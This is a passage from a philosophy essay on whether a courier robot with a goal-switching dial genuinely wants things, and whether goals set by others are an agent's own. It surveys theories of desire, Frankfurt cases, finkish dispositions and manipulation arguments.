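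This might seem to make desires too easy to have. Dennett points out that one could describe a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but everyone already knew that and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a stricter requirement. Explaining an animal's behaviour by its wants is justified when this groups together behaviours that a chemical explanation would leave unconnected, such as the various things the animal does to get food. The courier meets this requirement. Taking the ring road, waiting for the gates to open and trying the side entrance have little in common mechanically, but they are all ways of getting parcels into the plant.

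Dennett grants a thermostat a few beliefs and desires, such as the belief that the room is too cold and the desire that the boiler be on. He admits that this exaggerates what it understands. The same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it had different inputs and outputs, so very little about the device itself makes its states about temperature.

Dennett then imagines giving the device an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that somebody can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It can also buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each of these connections to the world makes the ascription less arbitrary, because it rules out some of the other things the device's states might have been about. A device that detects shivering and buys fuel would be useless for controlling a train,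 and it is hard to think of any job it could be doing except keeping a room warm.

Dennett remarks that a device with such rich connections to the world is no longer easy to switch to another task. Moving a thermostat from a room to a water tank is a switch of this kind, because it changes what the thermostat's states are about. Turning its dial from 20 degrees to 22 only gives it a new target for the same room. The courier robot's dial also changes only the target, since the robot's states are still about the same streets and parcels, so rich connections make the robot hard to reinterpret without making it hard to redirect.

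Another objection is that the method only reflects the observer's ignorance. Robert Nozick imagined Martians clever enough to predict everything people do from the movements of particles, without mentioning beliefs or desires. Dennett replies that they would miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many finger movements, all with the same effect on the market. A Martian who calculated only the actual movements would not see that the others would have worked just as well. This bears on the sceptic's claim that the dial, rather than a want, explains the courier's trip. Someone could trace every turn of the wheels back to the dial and still not notice that all the routes the robot might have taken end at the plant.

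Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, concentrated on speech. He thought that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs is all there is to learn. A courier that never talks would give his interpreter less evidence, but its detours are still behaviour. Where behaviour forms no clear pattern, interpretationists needn't insist that the agent has a definite desire. If children turn the dial every half minute, Dennett can say that there is no fact about exactly what the robot wants, as he does about people who seem to be deceiving themselves.

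### Looking inside the robot

On representational theories, a desire is an inner state with the right content and the right effects. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's three conditions for a psychological theory to count as positing beliefs and desires. The states it posits must have contents that the world can match or fail to match, they must cause things, and ordinary generalisations about beliefs and desires must be largely true of them. One such generalisation is that people who want something tend to do what they think will get it.

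Imagine two courier robots that behave identically. In the first, turning the dial replaces "parcels at their addresses" with "parcels at the plant" in the robot's planner, which then looks for a route that would make the new entry true. In the second, the dial selects one of two tables, each listing a wheel movement for every situation the robot could meet. On Fodor's conditions, the first robot wants the parcels recycled, and it wants this as soon as the entry changes. The second doesn't, because nothing inside it represents the parcels being at the plant. Stalnaker's definition gives both robots the same desire.

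The second courier would be very hard to build. Dennett notes that when a system has to deal with ten per cent more, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude, and a table covering every possible set of roadworks would soon be too large for any computer to store. So flexible behaviour is decent evidence of inner representation. It doesn't prove that the representations resemble sentences, which Dennett considers a promising hypothesis but not obviously true.

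Researchers can also look for representations directly. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment on a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The experimenters trained separate programs, called probes, to identify each of the board's 64 squares as black, white or blank from the network's internal activity. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that a desire requires dispositions to act as well as representations, and for good reason. An engineer who found a state representing "parcels at the plant" inside the courier robot would still need to check that the robot was trying to get parcels there, since it could equally well use that state to keep them away.

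Functionalists also consider an agent's internal states, but they identify a desire by its causal role. David Lewis takes this role from common sense, and the courier's new state fills much of it. The state works with the robot's beliefs to produce action, and perhaps directs its attention to signs for the plant, even if the robot takes no pleasure in arriving. Other functionalists, called psychofunctionalists, take the role from the scientific study of human cognition. They might deny that the courier wants anything at any setting, because its internal workings are too unlike ours.

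### Desire and learning

Timothy Schroeder thinks a mental state counts as a desire because of its role in learning. On his theory, an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. According to a review of his book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he uses "reward" mainly as experimental psychologists do, to mean anything that reinforces behaviour. If a rat gets food after pressing a lever, for example, it becomes more likely to press the lever again. The same journal's review of *In Praise of Desire*, a later book by Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly, explains that neither a push to act nor a feeling of pleasure is essential to desire on this account.

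Schroeder reached this theory by looking for the common cause in the brain of the things people associate with desire, such as action and pleasure, rather than by reflecting on the word "desire". He concluded that this cause was the system that releases dopamine. Carolyn Morillo had picked out the same system but thought that its activity was pleasure itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence against her view, including that rats deprived of the system still seem to enjoy tastes. The review of Schroeder's first book warns that some of his bolder claims are questionable, as might be expected of a theory that depends on a young science.

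On Schroeder's theory, what the courier wants depends on how it is wired. Suppose that each time a parcel reaches its address, a signal strengthens the choices that got it there. If the dial also controls this signal, the robot is ready to learn from successful trips to the plant as soon as the dial moves, so it wants the parcels recycled even before its first successful trip. If the dial controls only the route planner, the robot drives to the plant while its learning still favours deliveries, and it still wants to deliver. If the manufacturer turned off all its learning at the factory, the robot has no desires at either setting.

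The last result is hard to accept. If a woman's brain could no longer learn from rewards but she still went to the tap when she was thirsty, most people would say she wanted water. The theory also allows a creature to want sunny days without enjoying them or being inclined to do anything about them. Schroeder can reply that science sometimes shows the familiar signs of a thing are not essential to it. This is fair, but it makes the theory less useful for working out where the courier is going.

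Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, identifies a desire with the reward system's prediction that something will be rewarding, rather than with how the system treats that thing when it arrives. On this theory, if the courier can change its predictions only through experience, it will keep expecting reward from deliveries, and so keep wanting to deliver, for some time after the dial is turned. But the salt-starved rats that gnawed the lever suggest that this delay isn't inevitable.

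### Functions that take time to acquire

On Fred Dretske's and Ruth Millikan's theories, the answer depends partly on the robot's past. Schroeder developed his theory from Dretske's view that desires determine which outcomes drive learning, but Dretske also used history to explain what inner states represent. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain it, a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of its learning period. For Millikan, the relevant history is one of selection. The function of hearts is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping blood. In the same way, a desire is a state whose function is to bring about its own satisfaction.

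This approach has the advantage of making sense of failure. Suppose grit gets into the courier's electronics, and with its dial at "deliver" it reliably goes to the river. If desires are just dispositions, the robot seems to want the parcels in the river. If desires have functions, the robot may still want to deliver them and be malfunctioning. The approach also handles Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player who believes that a certain kind of serve will make him double fault, and whose belief makes him so nervous that he serves that way. The belief disposes him to double fault, but that isn't its function.

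The implication for the courier depends on whether anyone has used the recycling setting before. If the manufacturer trained the robot at both settings, and kept the recycling circuits because they got parcels to the plant, the recycling state already has a function. The robot then wants to recycle as soon as the dial activates that state, even after ten years of deliveries. If the setting is untried and no learning or selection has shaped the state it produces, then on a strict historical view the robot drives to the plant without yet wanting to recycle. It acquires the desire later if the state persists because of what it achieves, but there is no obvious day on which this happens. If somebody turned the dial back, the old desire to deliver would return at once, with its ten-year history intact.

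Millikan can avoid much of this delay, because she allows new states to derive functions from the mechanisms that produce them. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching its background, so if the animal sits on something no chameleon has ever sat on, its new pattern still has the function of hiding it there. Similarly, if the engineers designed the dial to make the robot pursue whatever the label says, a setting that nobody has tried might have a function from the start. This helps less on Dretske's account, which emphasises what the agent itself has learned. On both accounts, the problem is the missing history rather than the dial, since a new robot without a dial would also lack that history if it had been neither designed nor trained for its task.

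To test how much history matters, suppose lightning strikes a scrapyard and by chance assembles an exact copy of the courier, with its dial at "recycle" and eleven parcels on board. The copy sets off for the plant and finds its way around the roadworks. By Stalnaker's definition, it wants the parcels recycled, and Dennett's method predicts its movements as well as it predicts the original's. On Schroeder's theory, the copy has the same desires as the original because their learning systems work the same way. On a strict historical view, the copy wants nothing, even though it would take the same route to the same gate as the original.

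Davidson told a similar story in 1987, in which lightning in a swamp creates his exact double. He denied that the double would have thoughts, because it had never learned its words in circumstances that could give them meaning. So although he was an interpretationist, he didn't think present behaviour was enough for having thoughts.

Someone who agrees with him can point out that an exact copy of a banknote is still a forgery. History also explains why the original courier's insides are arranged so that it gets parcels to the right places, while in the copy that arrangement is a coincidence. But this explains how the courier came to be good at pursuing a goal, and the copy is just as good at it. If we believe in desires because they explain what an agent does now, it's hard to see why the copy's state explains any less. History seems more useful for deciding when a robot is malfunctioning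 than for deciding whether it wants anything.

### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers challenge any theory that ties desire to behaviour. They are intelligent creatures rooted to the surface of a planet and "profoundly interested in the local weather", in a passage quoted in Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018). They have beliefs, emotions and desires, but no disposition to act. One of them might long for sunshine and be delighted when it comes. If somebody used a dial to switch its desire from sun to rain, its behaviour would not change, but it would start to enjoy rain.

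A natural reply is that the Weather Watchers would act if they could. This works for a courier whose wheels are off for repair, because it will set out for the plant once a mechanic puts them back. It is less convincing for creatures that have never had anything like wheels. Milligan objects in *Whimsical Desires* that if we are this generous about the conditions under which a disposition would show itself, we can always say that someone with a desire has a disposition to act. We would then learn very little from the claim that desires come with dispositions to act.

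Human beings also have desires that don't call for action. Wall (2009), in *Are there passive desires?*, discusses wanting your child to pass her exams on her own. If you helped her, you would prevent what you wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Wall one defence of the dispositional view, which is that the parent is still disposed to act, but reasonable people are unlikely to act on that disposition.

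Even if the Weather Watchers have desires, this only shows that an agent can have desires without dispositions to act. A sceptic about the courier needs to show that an agent can have all the right dispositions and no desires. For that, Strawson relies on his view that desire requires consciousness. In *Mental Reality*, he illustrates it with a machine that has a round hole and a square hole and sorts shapes into two boxes. People can sort shapes too, but we are reluctant to say that the machine has a mental ability. Strawson says he is expounding an intuition, not offering an argument. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have the opposite intuition. They think that if advanced aliens contacted us, we could plausibly know that the aliens had desires while remaining unsure whether the aliens were conscious.

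Strawson also thinks that desire is closely tied to pleasure. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees with him that the Weather Watchers defeat the dispositional view, but finds little argument for the link to pleasure. If Strawson is right, the courier's desires depend on what it would enjoy. Suppose it had always enjoyed making deliveries and its dial controlled only its steering. It would then drive to the plant without wanting to recycle anything. If the dial also made it enjoy recycling, it would start wanting to recycle immediately.

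The table gives the verdicts on the courier just after the dial has turned, before it has recycled a single parcel.

| Theory | Does the courier want the parcels recycled? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional (Stalnaker) | Yes | Whether it would now act in ways that get them recycled, supposing its beliefs are true |
| Interpretationist (Dennett) | Yes | Whether ascribing the desire reliably predicts its behaviour |
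| Representational (Fodor) | Yes, if the dial changes the goal in its planner; no, if the dial only selects a table of movements | Whether an inner state represents the parcels being recycled and leads the robot to make that happen |
| Reward-based (Schroeder) | Yes, if the dial also controls its learning | Whether representing the parcels as recycled would reinforce its behaviour |
| Historical (Dretske) | Yes, if it trained at this setting; otherwise not yet | What its own learning has shaped the state to do |
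| Historical (Millikan) | Yes, if the setting or the dial mechanism has a suitable history | Whether selection has given the state a function, directly or through the dial |
| Pleasure-based (Strawson) | Only if it has feelings and the dial changes what it enjoys | Whether it would take pleasure in the parcels seeming to be recycled |

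## Does it matter that a goal could be switched, if nobody switches it?

Suppose nobody has touched the courier robot's dial in ten years of deliveries. Anyone who thinks the dial still makes the robot's goal less genuine has to explain why an unused possibility matters. A well-known argument about free will gives some reason to think that such possibilities often don't matter.

### A device that never acts

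Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued against the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. He imagined that Black wants Jones to perform an action. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before he chooses one of the options. If Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will make him decide in favour, using a threat, a potion or direct manipulation of his brain. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as if Black had not been there. Frankfurt adds that a machine could take Black's place.

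Black's readiness to step in left Jones no alternative, but it played no part in leading him to act. Without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons. Frankfurt thinks it would be gratuitous to judge what Jones did by a fact that doesn't help explain why he did it.

The courier's dial differs from Black in that its setting may be part of the reason the robot wants to deliver parcels, as the crisps were part of the reason for the thirst. But the dial's ability to move explains nothing the robot has done in ten years. If the owner had welded the dial in place on the first morning, the robot would have taken the same detours for the same reasons. The sceptical argument about switchable agents infers what explains an agent's behaviour from what its dial can do, and that inference fails when nobody has touched the dial.

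Some objections to Frankfurt matter less when the subject is goals. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, a set of course notes, describes the "flicker of freedom" reply. Black needs a sign that Jones is about to decide differently, and Jones could have given or withheld that sign, so he still had a small alternative. Kadri Vihvelin argues in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that Frankfurt's stories shouldn't change the mind of anyone who starts from the commonsense view that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. But common sense doesn't hold that wanting something requires being unable to want anything else. A thirsty woman really wants water, even though drinking a jug would soon change what she wants.

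In another respect, the comparison with responsibility makes the case for the courier's having goals look stronger than it is. Frankfurt asks what actually led Jones to act, whereas having a goal depends partly on what an agent would do in situations that never arise. We say that the courier wants to deliver parcels partly because it would look for another road if the bridge closed. So we can't dismiss a possibility as irrelevant just because it is never realised.

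Levy's *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* makes a related point about abilities. A Frankfurt enabler stands ready to help an agent act if a signal comes. Suppose the courier robot's motors are too weak for heavy parcels, but an engineer is watching and will boost them as soon as it tries to lift one. The robot arguably can deliver heavy parcels, even on a day when every parcel is light and the engineer does nothing. Levy concludes that interventions that never happen can affect what an agent is capable of, and he sees no principled reason to count them when they would help but ignore them in Frankfurt's cases. If he is right, we need to know which of these interventions could also affect what an agent wants.

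### Glasses, wires and wants

The obvious definition of a disposition uses a single conditional, such as "a glass is fragile if it would break when struck." *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk 2010) describes a counterexample that the philosopher C. B. Martin published in 1994. A machine called an electro-fink monitors a live wire and cuts the power when a conductor touches it. The wire is live, but no current would flow if you touched it. Philosophers call a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as it was tested.

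David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, gives the example of a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass. He leaves it as it is, but he has resolved that if anything strikes it, he will immediately cast a spell that stops it being fragile before it can break. The glass is an exact copy of others from the same production line, and Lewis thinks it is just as fragile as they are, even though it wouldn't break if struck.

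His repair is to ask what would happen if the glass kept the inner property that makes it fragile. In full, a thing x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has some intrinsic property B at t that meets the following condition:

> For some later time t′, if x underwent s at t and kept B until t′, then s and x's having B would together cause x to give r, and no other intrinsic property of x would be needed to complete the cause.

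An intrinsic property of x is one that an exact copy of x would share whatever its surroundings. The last clause excludes a glass that has only half of what it takes to break and would gain the other half when struck. The sorcerer's glass passes the test because a blow would break it if it kept its present structure.

Suppose a prankster follows the courier all day, ready to turn its dial to "recycle" as soon as it meets roadworks, but the streets are clear. If the road to Mill Lane were closed, the courier would not find a detour, because the prankster would turn the dial first. But its planner is now in a state that makes it choose routes to the addresses on the labels. If it met roadworks and stayed in that state, it would find the detour. So by Lewis's test, until the prankster acts, the courier is disposed to get parcels to their addresses. If desires are dispositions to act, it also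 wants to get them there. That view of desire faces serious objections, but Ashwell (2014) suggests that recent work on dispositions may undermine some of the assumptions behind those objections.

Most dials threaten the courier's goal less than the prankster does, because they have no connection with roadworks. If the courier met roadworks on a day when nobody was near its back, it would find a way round, so it passes even the simple test that Martin refuted. If an agent can still have a want when a device would remove that want whenever it was about to affect behaviour, then an agent can still have a want when it has a dial that nobody intends to touch.

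Lewis would probably also reject Levy's account of the heavy parcels. He describes Willie, a weakling and a pacifist whose very big brother is neither. Anyone who picks on Willie will get hurt, but Lewis says that the disposition to hurt them belongs to the brother. Likewise, he could say that the power to lift heavy parcels belongs to the courier and the engineer together. Levy thinks that the urge to leave out such bystanders comes from the mistaken idea that minds depend only on what is inside the agent. Even if he is right, his engineer would step in whenever the robot tried to lift something heavy, whereas nothing the courier does while pursuing its deliveries would cause anyone to turn an ordinary dial.

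### A switch inside the agent

The strongest reply to the argument from dispositions is based on the fact that the dial is part of the robot, whereas the sorcerer stands outside the glass. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird imagine that the sorcerer enchants the glass itself, giving it an inner property that would destroy its brittle structure on impact. They think it is plausible that this glass isn't fragile.

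Cohen and Handfield (2007), in *Finking Frankfurt*, support the same verdict with a test from the philosopher Sungho Choi. The test is whether any exact copy of the object, under the same laws of nature, clearly has the disposition. A copy of Lewis's glass does if no sorcerer is around, but every copy of the enchanted glass is enchanted too, so none clearly does. Similarly, if the manufacturer puts a chip in the courier that switches it to recycling whenever it meets roadworks, every copy of this robot has the chip, and none would deliver a parcel past a closed road. Perhaps its goal was always closer to "deliver the parcels if the road is open, otherwise recycle them" than to simply delivering them.

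Randolph Clarke disagrees. In one of his examples, which Kittle (2015) discusses in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, a strong man acquires an inner property that saps his strength, but only when he touches something heavy. Clarke thinks the man is still strong until he touches it. Choi replies that this reasoning would give ordinary things absurd dispositions. Aluminium, for example, would be disposed to rust, because it has the kind of structure that gives other metals that disposition, even though a layer of its own oxide quickly forms and protects it. *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) supports Clarke by arguing that anyone who accepts external finks should accept internal ones too.

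Kittle suggests that the answer depends partly on how often a disposition has to show itself. As a boy, Clarke broke clear of the defenders in a game of American football but dropped the ball before he reached the goal. He might count as disposed to score if he would do so in 30 per cent of such situations, and as disposed to drop the ball if he would do so in 20 per cent. He could have both dispositions at once. But a bird that would fly almost every time it tried could not also have a strong disposition to fall in the same circumstances. By this standard, the courier could have little disposition to deliver past roadworks if the chip always switched it there, but could have a strong one if the chip rarely did so.

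Unlike the chip, a dial needs something else to turn it. Handfield and Bird's own example of a nuclear reactor shows why this matters. A pile of uranium is large enough to melt down, and boron rods hang above it. If radiation rises, a fail-safe mechanism drops the rods into the pile and stops the meltdown. The uranium alone is disposed to melt down. The uranium and raised rods together are also disposed to melt down, though finkishly, because that combination doesn't include the mechanism that would lower the rods. The disposition disappears only when we count the fail-safe as part of the object. A courier with a dial is like the uranium with its rods raised, because it contains the equipment for changing its goal but not whatever would set that equipment off. So even if internal finks remove dispositions, the courier is still disposed to deliver.

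### Where the agent ends

Suppose an operator at the depot controls the dial remotely and always switches the courier robot to recycling when it meets a closed road. The robot is still disposed to deliver past closed roads, but the robot and operator together are not. Whether the agent wants to deliver past closed roads therefore seems to depend on whether we count the robot alone as the agent, or the robot and operator together.

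Handfield and Bird raise a similar difficulty about a pocket calculator with a ten-digit display. Anyone who says that the processor can add any two numbers, and that only the memory and display limit it, needs a reason to think that the processor alone determines what the calculator is disposed to do, rather than the processor and memory together. Handfield and Bird call this the privileging problem and think it may have an answer, though they know of nobody who has given one.

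The robot's casing is a poor boundary for the agent because, as Handfield and Bird point out, being inside something doesn't make a thing intrinsic to it. A man sitting in his office is not an intrinsic feature of the office. For wants, it may be more useful to ask what makes the dial move. If the operator turns it because she has changed her mind about the parcels, her reasons aren't part of the robot's planning, and it makes sense to treat her as a separate agent. If a built-in chip turns it in response to what the robot learns about the streets, the chip looks more like part of how the robot decides where to go. Even if the operator counted as part of the agent, that agent would still have goals, since she and the robot together steer parcels towards one destination or another.

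Frankfurt's point about explanation depends less on where we draw the boundary. Cohen and Handfield discuss another of his examples, a willing addict who takes a drug so regularly and gladly that the craving that would force her to take it never arises. Her addiction acts as a standby device inside her. They argue that it removes any disposition to refrain, but they still find her responsible, because her own choice to take the drug seems sufficient. Similarly, a chip that has never switched the courier's goal may affect how we should describe that goal, but it didn't cause any of the courier's deliveries.

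### When the dial keeps moving

Frankfurt's test gives a different result once somebody actually turns the dial, whether or not that changes whose goal it is. If children switch the robot to recycling halfway to Mill Lane, their interference helps explain why the parcel never arrives, because the robot would otherwise have kept going.

A simple calculation shows how much the frequency matters. Suppose switches arrive at random at an average rate r, and a task takes time T. If we divide the task into n short intervals, the chance of getting through each one without a switch is about 1 − rT/n. The chance of getting through all of them approaches an exponential as the intervals shrink:

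$$P(\text{no switch during the task})=\lim_{n\to\infty}\left(1-\frac{rT}{n}\right)^{n}=e^{-rT}$$

If switches happen once every 100 hours on average, the switching rate r is 0.01 per hour, and a goal has a 0.99 chance of lasting through a one-hour task and a 0.92 chance of lasting through an eight-hour round. If they happen once every half hour on average, r is 2 per hour, and the chances fall to 0.14 and about one in nine million.

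The rate measures how often somebody turns the dial, regardless of how easily it turns. If nobody touches a loose dial, its rate is zero and the goal is certain to survive. A stiff dial may still have a high rate if many people can reach it. The calculation also treats any switch as the end of the goal, though the courier might still deliver the parcel if someone turned the dial back a minute later.

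Frequent switching weakens the case that the agent has goals, because a disposition can need time to have its effect. In Lewis's version of Martin's example, the wire is disposed to carry enough current for long enough to electrocute someone, and a circuit breaker can interrupt the process after it has begun. Delivering a parcel also takes time. By Lewis's test, the agent may want to deliver whenever the dial points to "deliver", because it would finish the job if it stayed in that state. But if it rarely stays there for long, we can predict little about where the parcels will be at noon from what it wants at nine o'clock. For an interpretationist, there may then be no fact about exactly what it wants.

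There is no particular probability at which the goal disappears, and the length of the task matters as much as the rate of switching. A courier whose dial moved every half hour on average would still have a 94 per cent chance of getting through a two-minute task without a switch. We could sensibly say it wants to carry a parcel from the van to the front door, even if it had almost no chance of keeping the goal of finishing the morning's round.

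## Is a goal the agent's own if someone else put it there?

Suppose the courier robot's owner turns its dial from "deliver" to "recycle" one night and never touches it again. From the next morning, the robot sets off for the recycling plant every day for years. Its new goal is as stable as the old one was. On most theories of desire, it now wants the parcels recycled, though on some it came to want this only after learning the new job. But it is still unclear whether the desire is the robot's own, since someone else chose it.

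In one sense, a desire belongs to whoever has it, just as a headache does. The desire to recycle is the robot's in this sense even if the owner secretly hates recycling. In a stronger sense, a desire is an agent's own only if acting on it is a way of governing herself, or makes her responsible for what she does. A smoker who has spent years trying to quit has a craving that is hers in the first sense, but she may feel that it rules her. An agent can also be autonomous without being responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes autonomous agents as self-governing and notes that someone could govern herself without being able to tell right from wrong, and so might not be to blame for doing wrong.

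The sceptical argument about switchable agents depends on the weaker sense of "own", in which a desire is the agent's own if the agent has it. If the robot has the desire, the desire can explain why it drives to the plant, whoever put it there.

### Wanting to want something

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt proposes that you act freely when you want to be moved by the desire that moves you. This is also a test of whether a desire is your own in the stronger sense. It depends on what Frankfurt calls second-order volitions, which are desires about which desire moves you to act. Not every desire about a desire is of this kind. In an example retold in *Frankfurt's Theory*, a set of course notes, a psychologist who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for drugs, so as to understand her patients, without wanting to take any. An unwilling addict, however,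 wants the drug and also wants not to be moved by that desire. When it moves him anyway, he can say that the force moving him isn't his own.

Frankfurt calls an agent with no second-order volitions a wanton. A wanton may have conflicting desires, but doesn't care which prevails. The courier is presumably a wanton, since it thinks about roads and parcels and never about its own wants. On this account, its goals aren't its own in the stronger sense at either setting. But the same is true of its twin without a dial, so the dial isn't the reason.

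An engineer could build a more reflective courier that approves or disapproves of its own wants. If the dial changed only the robot's first-order goal, the robot would drive to the plant wishing that it still wanted to deliver, like the unwilling addict. A more thorough dial would also change what the robot approves of, and the robot would then recycle wholeheartedly. Frankfurt's account seems to imply that the new desire is the robot's own only in the second case. Many people find this backwards, because the thorough dial interferes more.

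Frankfurt accepted that a desire can be a person's own even if someone else put it there. In a passage quoted in Mele's *Moral Responsibility* (2025), he says that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, then as far as his responsibility is concerned "it really does not matter how he got that way". He adds that the desire must be reasonably well integrated with the rest of the person's psychology. This rules out a sudden urge that makes no sense to the person, but a competent manipulator would implant a desire that fits.

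### Ann and Beth

Mele's best-known case against this view comes from his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values many other things more than philosophy, and has thought carefully about why. (This is a different Beth from the one who wakes up with a killer's values.) Their dean wants Beth to be more productive, so he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann and enjoys it as much. If she reflects on her new life, she approves of it, as Ann approves of hers.

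If autonomy depends only on what an agent is like now, Ann and Beth must be equally autonomous. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous in living by her values and Beth isn't, so history must matter. Someone who agrees with Frankfurt will reply that Beth has been wronged, and that we are mistaking our anger at the dean for an insight into what she is like now. But that anger doesn't fully explain why we doubt that Beth's values are her own. If the dean had stolen her car, we would be angry with him without doubting that her desire to get to work was her own.

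Mele has since proposed a more exact condition. On his view, an agent does not act freely, and is not morally responsible for an action, if all of the following are true:

1. For years, until the manipulation, her values ruled out even wanting to do that kind of thing.
2. She was morally responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, to which she didn't consent and for which she isn't responsible, suddenly transformed her values and made the action attractive.
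4. As a result, either she can't bring herself to do otherwise, or she can do so only because of other values that the manipulators gave her, which are radically unlike the ones they erased.

This rules out a certain kind of past but doesn't require an agent to have a past at all. Mele leaves out that requirement because of imaginary beings such as Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values and the power to shed any value she likes. Mele doesn't claim to know whether Athena is possible, but if she is, perhaps she could be responsible for the first thing she does.

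The reflective courier doesn't meet all four conditions when its dial turns. It may have been devoted to delivery for ten years, but it doesn't meet the second condition unless it was responsible for that devotion. The courier may still be unfree, because Mele's condition describes only one way of being unfree. He discusses a similar gap using Mike, a rascal too young to have been responsible for anything. Manipulators give Mike a nicer child's values overnight, and the next day he is kind to a playmate. Mele is strongly inclined to say that Mike isn't responsible for this, because the kindness came from the implanted values and he would have had no chance of showing it without them. Michael McKenna disagrees for much the same reason as Cyr, which is that nobody chooses the values she starts life with.

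Not every implant has this effect. Mele imagines Phil, a kind man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons secretly reverse this belief while he sleeps. The next day he helps build a house for charity, as he often does, but now thinks he deserves some credit. Few people would disagree. The surgery changed his opinion of himself, but he would have helped build the house without it.

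If Mele is right about Mike, the robot's history affects whether its goal is its own. Setting the dial at the factory gave the robot its first goal, whereas turning it ten years later replaced a goal that had guided all its work. A sceptic who objects to every goal that comes from outside has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom denies that they are different in any way that matters for responsibility, and thinks that ordinary people are in the same position. His target is compatibilism, the view that we can be free and responsible even if earlier events determine everything we do. Matheson (2015), in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, sets out the original version of Pereboom's argument. In each case Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. His desire to kill her fits his second-order desires, it is in character, and it isn't irresistible.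 He can also respond to moral reasons when the selfish ones are weaker. Only the cause of his reasoning changes:

1. Neuroscientists created Plum and control him by pushing buttons that produce his every state from moment to moment.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but can't control him directly afterwards.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
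4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a world where physical causes determine everything that happens.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. He then argues that there is no relevant difference between each case and the next, so Plum isn't responsible in the fourth either. One objection is that other people made Plum what he is in the first three cases but not in the fourth. In reply, Pereboom asks us to replace the neuroscientists with a machine that came into existence spontaneously, without a designer. Plum seems no more responsible when the machine controls him. Pereboom concludes that Plum isn't responsible in any of the cases because factors beyond his control determine what he does. Matheson thinks the machine case is pivotal, because without it a critic can say that we are reacting to the manipulators in the early cases, and that our reaction is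 no evidence about a world without them.

Garnett (2015) uses the image of marionettes to ask compatibilists why it should matter that a person pulls our strings, if natural forces can pull them without making us unfree. McKenna runs the four-case argument in reverse. He starts with the fourth case, where it isn't clear that the ordinary Plum lacks responsibility, and works back to the first. If there are no relevant differences between the cases, it isn't clear that the manipulated Plum lacks responsibility either. The dispute then depends largely on whether we are surer about the first case or the fourth.

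Whether or not Pereboom is right, his argument can't show that an agent's goals are worse than anyone else's because its owner can change them. If he is right, the owner's control over the agent's desires undermines responsibility no more than an ordinary childhood does. In the second, third and fourth of his cases, nobody doubts that Plum wants Ms White dead.

### Control that leaves no agent

In the first case, though, it isn't obvious that Plum is still doing anything. In *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, Demetriou (2010) points out a tension between the claim that the neuroscientists produce Plum's every state and the claim that he regulates his own behaviour. She asks whether the neuroscientists or Plum controls what happens next.

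Perhaps Plum's own states would have been enough to lead to the murder, and the neuroscientists' signals are a second sufficient cause. Then he would have killed Ms White without the signals, and a compatibilist can hold him responsible. Or perhaps each of Plum's states triggers the button press that produces the next one, so that the neuroscientists act like a prosthetic nerve. Plum would be a strange agent, but his thoughts would still lead to his actions. The remaining possibility is that the neuroscientists decide for their own reasons which state he will be in at each moment. In that case none of Plum's states causes the next. He is like a man in a film who seems to fall because another man hits him, when the projector produces both the punch and the fall.

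Demetriou concludes that in this last version Plum isn't an agent at all, even if his experience is exactly like an agent's, and even if the neuroscientists happen to choose the states he would have had without them. The Plum of the fourth case is different because his earlier thoughts cause his later ones. A compatibilist can therefore explain why the first Plum isn't responsible without saying the same about everyone else. In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff similarly argues that direct manipulation changes the causal process so much that it no longer counts as an exercise of the victim's intentional agency.

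Demetriou extends the objection to the second case by assuming that the programming produces each of Plum's states, just as the neuroscientists do in the first. She admits that the objection fails if the neuroscientists create Plum with a certain character and then leave him alone. She regards the argument based on that version of the case as a new and better one, which needs a different answer.

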